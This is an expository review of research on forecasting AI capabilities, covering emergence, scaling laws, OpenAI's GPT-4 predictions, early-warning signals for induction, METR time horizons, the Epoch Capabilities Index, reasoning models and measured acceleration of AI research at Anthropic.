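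Users often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a cyber attack with one wrong step may fail. Exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, is therefore close to what matters to people who use the program or defend against the attack, and exact-match scores do rise steeply. For this reason, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smoother measure does not explain the sudden rise in the score people care about.

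A smooth measure can still help forecasters, but only if they can convert it back into the strict score, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a task needs 200 correct tokens and a forecaster cannot tell whether the next model's per-token accuracy will be 0.990 or 0.995. The forecast success rate for the whole task then ranges from 13% to 37%. Wei and colleagues had already encountered a similar problem on six BIG-Bench tasks. The probability that small models gave to the correct answers rose steadily with scale while their scores were still near chance, but this did not show at what scale the scores would rise.

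*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. If the three wrong options share the rest equally, each gets about 23% and the model scores a point. If one wrong option gets 40%, the model scores nothing. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how much probability the model will give the right option and how it will divide the rest among the wrong ones.

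Some jumps remain even under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, cites further evidence of such emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responded to criticism of accuracy thresholds by using continuous measurements instead, and still found discontinuous behaviour.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

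The best-known attempt to forecast a large model's abilities from small ones is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss, which is the average surprisal of the model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results from the run, and the prediction closely matched the final loss.

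A loss does not tell anyone what a model can do, so OpenAI also made predictions for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems in Python. This time it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where the average runs over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the other groups did almost as well, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 fell short of the prediction.

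This success is limited evidence about early warning because OpenAI left out the hardest problems. The formula requires a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model used to fit it had solved at least once in many attempts. The method therefore forecasts improvement only on problems that small models can occasionally solve, not on those where an ability would seem to appear suddenly.

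OpenAI also gave hindsight neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but it rose with GPT-4, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have got the direction wrong. OpenAI also published no forecast for the best-known result in the GPT-4 technical report, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth.

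### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the correct option, and found the same turning point. This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every case. The Brier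 score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve it just by spreading its probability more evenly over the wrong options.

The threshold could help a forecaster only after some model has crossed it. Because it was the same for models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, a developer could train a small model for a long time, note the loss at which an ability appears, and estimate when a larger model will reach that loss. Scores from models that haven't crossed the threshold don't show where it is. Du and colleagues trained 28 of the smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training data, the architecture and how text is split into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to another developer's models.

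### Repeated sampling to find tiny success rates

Hu and colleagues looked for abilities before they show up in ordinary test scores. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If it takes $K$ attempts to get $r$ successes, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. A model that would score zero on a normal test may succeed once in 50,000 attempts, and a somewhat larger one once in 10,000, which is enough to start a trend line.

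From the scaling law for loss they derived a law for the success rate of a model with $N$ parameters:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual | Error relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
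| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract features the 0.05% figure, which is the best of the four. The predicted model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and on two of the tasks it failed more than 99% of the time. Hu and colleagues predicted small changes in rare successes, not when a model becomes useful or dangerous. The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses obscure the signal.

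Some abilities did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success rose faster and faster relative to the law as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues found a formula that describes the accelerating curves, but they fitted it after seeing the results and did not use it to predict a new model's performance. They propose that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one too weak to matter in small models can take over in large ones. If so, an ability that improves smoothly in small models could still jump in larger ones.

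### Forecasting scores from compute and partial training

More recent work mostly forecasts scores that have already begun to rise. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, skip the loss and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from training compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers first subtracted the score that guessing would earn. They fitted the law only to runs at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy, so the method can't forecast an ability until some runs already show it. The largest average forecast error was 5.6 percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

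Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a way to get useful measurements from models that still fail at a task. They gave the model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. The researchers computed 80 such measures and chose the one that extrapolated best within the early part of training. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved during training. Using versions up to step 80,000, they predicted scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. Their average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. However, their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and all ten were multiple-choice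 tests that don't require hard reasoning. The test also covered only further training of the same model, so the results may not carry over to a larger one.

Another line of work predicts what one model will achieve with more attempts. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This matters for safety because a model with millions of users gets many attempts. To predict success rates over many attempts from a smaller number, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate how difficulty varies across the problems and spend more of their attempts on the hardest ones. Their predictions were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods for every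 model, number of attempts and budget they tried. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to systems that learn from their failures. It also estimates the rare successes of an existing model rather than the abilities of future ones.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models trained by others to estimate a limit for each level of compute, which is the benchmark score that 98% of models should fall below. It then checks the limit on models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, the limit for the same compute kept rising because developers were getting more out of each model. The study is one of the few with a naive baseline. A limit that ignored compute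 was off by 3.6 points on average, while the fitted limit was off by 2.2.

| Study | What goes in | How far ahead | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Coding pass rates of small models | Up to 1,000 times the compute or more | No figure published |
| Du and colleagues | Training loss | No forecast of an unseen model | None to report |
| Hu and colleagues | Success rates from up to 100,000 attempts | 1.6 times the parameters | 0.05% to 19% of the true rate, by task |
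| Krajewski and colleagues | Training compute and earlier scores | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Token predictions on expert solutions | About 18 times the training steps | 2.4 points |
| Kazdan and colleagues | 1 to 100 attempts per problem | Up to 1,000 attempts, same model | At or below that of earlier methods |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compute and scores of released models | About three months, within the same range of compute | 2.2 points (share of models below the limit) |

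OpenAI's extrapolation is by far the longest, and it is the only forecast from smaller models here without a published error figure. The others extend only as far as a developer could go in one generation of models. Even over such distances, forecasts do not usually succeed. According to Patel and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

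### A forecast with lead times and false alarms

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured both how early a warning would come and how often it would be false, which is rare in this field. A close match between predicted and actual scores does not show either. The ability studied was induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a passage mentions Ada Lovelace and later the name "Ada" again, a model with this ability expects "Lovelace" to follow. Models acquire induction abruptly during training, and it depends partly on a known component, the previous-token head, which links each token to the one just before it. Howe's rule gives a warning when the score for this component passes a fixed level.

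Howe trained 30 small transformers, the standard type of language model, on an artificial language. Each had two layers, and they differed only in their random starting values. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. They formed the component in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The component formed a median of 975 steps before the model acquired induction, about 15% of the training up to that point.

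A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation of 0.977 but a median lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe had picked its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. The rule detected the ability at about the time it appeared. Howe had planned in advance to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, which was the same for both.

Howe used 15 of the runs to estimate a 300-step interval in which induction should follow the alarm. Induction appeared within that interval in all 15 other runs. Suppose one forecaster knows only that induction appears between steps 5,650 and 7,400 and considers every step equally likely, while another puts 90% probability on Howe's interval. When the interval is right, the second forecaster's surprisal is about 2.4 bits lower per run. That is a large gain, but it concerns only which of 30 nearly identical models learns a skill first.

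Howe tested the rule for false alarms on fifteen training runs in which the model never develops the ability. In ten, Howe removed all repetition from the training text, which left the model nothing to learn induction from. In the other five, the model had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The rule raised no false alarms.

Howe then designed a language to defeat the rule. In it, knowing the previous token directly helps to predict the next one, so models form the component whether or not they can learn induction. The rule gave false alarms on all ten runs in which Howe had blocked induction. A stricter rule, which also required the model to show some early improvement at copying, gave none. On the ten unblocked runs in the same language, the stricter rule had a median lead of 1,900 steps and ranked the arrival times perfectly. Across all the experiments, it gave no false alarms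 on 33 blocked runs. That is encouraging, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9% would still give no false alarms in 33 runs about 5% of the time.

Howe also fixed the original rule in advance and tried it on new settings:

- On a wider model with less repetition in the text, the predicted interval contained the arrival time in 10 of 10 runs.

- On a new artificial language, it did so in 9 of 10.

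- On a new learning rate (how far each training step changes the model), a revised rule succeeded in 5 of 5.

The revision was necessary because the 975-step gap is not constant. Halving the learning rate more than doubled it, as did halving the amount of text in each step. But the alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the time the ability took to arrive, about 84% across 80 runs. Howe's revised rule therefore predicts induction at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. This rule works in more settings but is considerably less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted interval is 1,250 steps wide, about four times the original width.

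Howe also reports attempts that failed. In separate experiments on small models that first memorize their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, the monitor that best avoided false alarms no longer gave advance warning when Howe changed the training method. Developers change their training methods often, so this would be a serious problem in practice. A different signal, which needed no knowledge of the task, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms when Howe tested it on new runs.

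The study covers only one skill, in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Howe knew beforehand which component to watch, but nobody knows of such a component for most abilities that worry people. Howe is also the only author, and registered the predictions in the project's own public code repository, not with a third party. The component also formed before induction in all seven series of larger public models that Howe examined. But the five series from one family, Pythia, all acquired induction at about the same point in training, and each has only one run per setting, so they cannot be used to test whether the rule predicts differences between runs. A frontier developer also has only one large run and no blocked copies to compare it with.

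### Why outsiders can seldom check a frontier prediction

In controlled settings, researchers can forecast an ability fairly well if smaller models already show some sign of it, or if they know which internal part of the model it depends on. They have had little success without either. A developer with a large computing budget and many unreleased models may be able to forecast better, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it can.

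Readers would need three things to check a prediction like OpenAI's: the original text of the prediction, the smaller models' scores and compute, and the results on every task the developer tried to predict. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the curve passes close to GPT-4's result, but they cannot fully reproduce the prediction or tell how many other methods OpenAI tried first.

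Lack of access to models has also limited the evidence in the dispute over emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were all said to have emergent abilities, because those models were private. Patel and colleagues used OLMo because its developers had released enough intermediate versions to fit a curve.

Selective publication is harder to fix. A company that makes 20 predictions and publishes only the three that came true will look prescient. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A public register would solve most of the problem. A company that feared giving away its plans could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its predictions before training and the full text afterwards, to prove it had not changed them. It would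 also have to commit to revealing all of them, including the failures. Without such a register, people outside the companies have to forecast mainly from the test scores of released models.

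## Extending benchmark trends, and the arrival of reasoning models

The usual way to forecast from published scores is to fit a curve to the best models over time and extend it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) begin by picking out the frontier, meaning the models that scored higher than every model before them. A straight line through frontier scores would eventually pass 100%, so they fit an S-shaped curve instead:

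$$\text{score} = \sigma(at + b)$$

Here $t$ is the release date, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, $a$ sets how steeply scores rise, and $b$ sets when they reach 50%. The forecast is the height of the curve at a later date.

A new benchmark has few scores to fit, so Pimpale and colleagues also tried predicting scores from a general measure of ability, such as a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They fitted a straight line to predict rating from release date, then an S-curve to predict benchmark score from rating.

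They tested these methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. For frontier models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from release date. It was 9.5 when they first predicted a model's Elo rating and then used that to predict its scores, and 8.2 when they replaced Elo with a measure combining the model's scores on several benchmarks. Both two-step methods worked better starting from release date than from training compute.

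The date predicts scores well because it stands in for everything that improves over time, including larger training runs and better methods. But extending the trend line assumes that these improvements will continue at the same combined rate. If a developer finds a new training method, there may be no sign of it in earlier scores.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wanted a measure that relates scores to human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which it published in March 2025, introduced the time horizon as that measure. METR reasoned that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, so the length of a task should be a good predictor of whether a model can do it.

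METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, and falls back on expert estimates where it has no reliable timings. Next it runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

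$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. METR also finds the 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 80%, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

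Finally, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits an exponential:

$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{d/T}$$

where $d$ is the date, $h_0$ the horizon at the start and $T$ the doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, $T$ came to about seven months.

A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, and it doesn't quite mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can grade them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times those that OpenAI and Google find in their own work. (The UK's AI Security Institute applies the same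 method to cyber tasks.)

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a trend line

The other widely used trend comes from the ECI, Epoch AI's combined scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the frontier rises in roughly a straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that line for three years adds 1.65 units, about one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

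Ho and colleagues also found that capability on this scale predicts METR's time horizons well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} \approx \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

A gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months. Because the two measures move together closely, finding the same bend in both is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

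### How far o1 and o3 moved the scores

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and previewed o3 in December. It trained these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching correct answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, and that o1 solved 74%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorization, GPT-4o scored 5%, while the o3 preview scored about 76%, and higher with far more computing power.

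A single benchmark can exaggerate or hide a jump in capability, depending on how its questions are spread across difficulty levels. Ho and colleagues' scale gives a steadier comparison. The last column below shows time horizons calculated with their formula.

| Model | Capability | Gain over GPT-4o | Implied time horizon, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | – | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 0.04 | 1.2 times |
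| o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.39 | 4 times |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.51 | 7 times |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.74 | 15 times |

The o1 and o3 figures are for the models' longest thinking setting, and the o3 figure is for the version OpenAI released in April 2025. METR's direct measurements agree fairly well with the last column. o3's horizon was about ten times GPT-4o's on METR's original tasks and about 24 times on a revised set.

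How far o1-mini was ahead of trend depends heavily on which trend we use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 0.21 units higher than GPT-4 (March 2023), which came out 15 months earlier. A line through those two scores predicts 1.85 for September 2024. o1-mini scored 0.31 units above that, which put it 22 months ahead. If we start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but use the slope of 0.55 units a year, o1-mini was less than five months ahead. Ho and colleagues fitted that steeper slope to data that already included reasoning models, so 22 months is closer to the error a forecaster would have made at the time. However, that estimate uses only two models, and nobody had this scale in 2024.

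### Who had predicted the method

The idea behind reasoning models was public well before September 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that prompting a model to write out its steps improved its answers. In 2023 Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* analyzed how developers could trade computing power used in training for computing power used in answering. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner came close to describing o1. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, correct their errors and think about a problem for much longer.

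These two arguments about how models might be improved owed little to capability evaluations. Neither included a probability that a model trained this way would reach a stated score by a stated date, so we can't calculate a surprisal for them. Evaluators also lacked the measures that would have made the jump easy to see. METR did not publish its time horizon until six months after o1 came out, and the paper on the ECI's method came later still.

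Forecasters knew about the method, but in 2025 some overestimated its effect. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. On that view, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In the thread tdo started, a commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, was 75%, while *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of that month.

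### Telling a bend from a jump

The first model above a trend line may be an unusually good model, a one-off jump after which progress returns to its old pace, or the start of a steeper line. More models are needed to tell these apart, and a little statistics shows how many. Suppose analysts fit a new line to $n$ models that come out at equal intervals of $\Delta$ months, and that models typically land a distance $s$ above or below their trend. The standard error of the new slope, which measures how far chance alone might shift it, is

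$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\Delta\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

If we measure progress in months at the old pace, the old slope is 1, and a doubling raises it to 2. If models scatter around the trend by about three months and a new frontier model comes out every two months, three models give a standard error of 1.06 on the new slope, which is as large as the change analysts are looking for. The standard error falls below half the change only with the fifth model, eight months after the first. In practice it would take longer, because the old slope is uncertain too.

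This fits what happened. In March 2025, half a year after o1, METR found that an exponential fitted its time-horizon data much better than a hyperbola, whose growth rate rises over time. That August, a commenter in tdo's thread took GPT-5's 80% horizon as strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth.

A clear answer came in April 2026, 19 months after o1. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures:

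- the ECI

- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon

- an index of mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems

- an index from WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and have no outside tools

They repeatedly fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later scores, and compared the errors, mainly over the following six months. They also dropped individual models or blocks of data to check whether the ranking of the curves was stable.

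Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the rate of growth precisely.

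WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted them best. This may be because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because one year of scores from before reasoning models was too little to detect a change in slope. The measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in other areas.

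The two lines are good evidence about what happened, but nobody could have used them to forecast o1, because drawing the second line requires scores from several reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

### A forecast from February 2025

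Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast five months after o1. It is unusually easy to check because they named three benchmarks and a date, January 2026. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified; Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution.

The researchers made one forecast for a simple agent (low elicitation) and another for the best published agents (high elicitation). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their simple agent scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best published agent scored 62.2%. They had no high-elicitation data for RE-Bench, so they made only the low-elicitation forecast.

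| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Result at end of 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | High forecast 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | High forecast 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | Low forecast 0.40 too low |

The results at the end of 2025 came from well-elicited models, so the fair comparison is with the high forecasts, where they exist. The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6.1 points too high, whereas a forecast of no change from 62.2% would have been 18.7 points too low. That gives a skill score of about 0.67, which is good for a forecast 11 months ahead. The high forecast may have been too high partly because it assumed that models can reach 100%, when some tasks in a benchmark may be faulty.

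On Cybench and RE-Bench, progress was considerably faster than forecast. Some of the RE-Bench error may reflect better elicitation rather than better models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored o1-style reasoning and "might thus be too conservative", which was correct on these two benchmarks. They knew about o1-style reasoning and the likely direction of their error, but they could not estimate its size from the trend.

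The headline forecasts are single numbers, so they have errors but no surprisal. The results also depend on the same few models and amount to little more than one independent test. (Crowds of forecasters predicted some of the same benchmarks.)

### A doubling time that depends on the starting year

In January 2026 METR revised its time horizon estimates. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then remeasured 14 models. The table shows the resulting doubling times.

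| Models counted | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the first row, METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The trend is faster for later starting years, as we would expect if progress had sped up. But the revised tasks also make progress since 2023 look faster than the original tasks do, even though the two columns cover mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

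*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the human timings are another source of error. METR's analysis treats each task's length as exact and leaves out the people who tried and failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test the remaining worry that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

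Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption in an analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon on the revised tasks was under four minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was an hour. Models passed through the easier range in the same period that reasoning models arrived, so some of the steepness of METR's plot in those years may come from using human time as the scale. That can't explain the acceleration in the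 ECI and the mathematics index, which don't use human timings.

### Running out of long tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast on 14 January 2026 that shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. At the time, the best model measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was the real one, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

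Extending METR's revised trends from a time horizon of five hours in mid-January to the end of December gives 17 hours with the doubling time of 196 days, 32 hours with the doubling time for models since 2023, and 76 hours with the one for models since 2024. The highest extrapolation is more than four times the lowest, though all three come from the same plot.

In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra had originally put the chance of a result above 40 hours at about 20%, so such a result would be a moderate surprise, with a surprisal of about 2.3 bits. But Cotra changed her expectations only seven weeks into a forecast meant to cover almost a year.

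The measurement behind the revision was very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. For o3, on the same suite, the interval ran from 74 to 201 minutes, or about six months of progress at the same rate.

The intervals widen because METR can locate the 50% point well only if it has many tasks around that length, some of which the model completes and some of which it fails. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Most of the evidence about where its success fell off therefore came from a handful of failures. The task lengths were also uncertain, because in January METR had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. In May, when it added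 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite could not reliably measure a value as high as Cotra's median of 24 hours.

More long tasks would help, but Cotra doubts that time horizon will remain a meaningful measure. Debugging a failing test is hard to split among several people, whereas a project of many months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. A model that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore handle much larger projects. Its time horizon would then suddenly become very long or stop being useful.

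METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, which matches METR's January estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 and is much shorter than the March 2025 estimate of seven months.

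The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend is therefore predicting progress on work that a program can check, and needs a separate argument to predict progress on other work.

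### Faster progress inside Anthropic

Trends through released models can also miss developers' best models, which are often unreleased. METR saw some of the missing data in 2026. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evidence consisted of about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

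The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this acceleration is in addition to theirs. Someone who extended the old trend in October 2025 would have been about 11 months behind a year later.

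Other reasonable choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

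Outsiders would have had trouble concluding from released models that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace of progress, could explain the public models alone. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If so, the pace has increased less than METR's headline figure suggests.

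Few people can settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the missing parts. Outside forecasters can treat the conclusion as the judgement of well-informed people, but they can't refit the curve with their own assumptions or check whether the redacted evidence supports 1.4 or 1.9.

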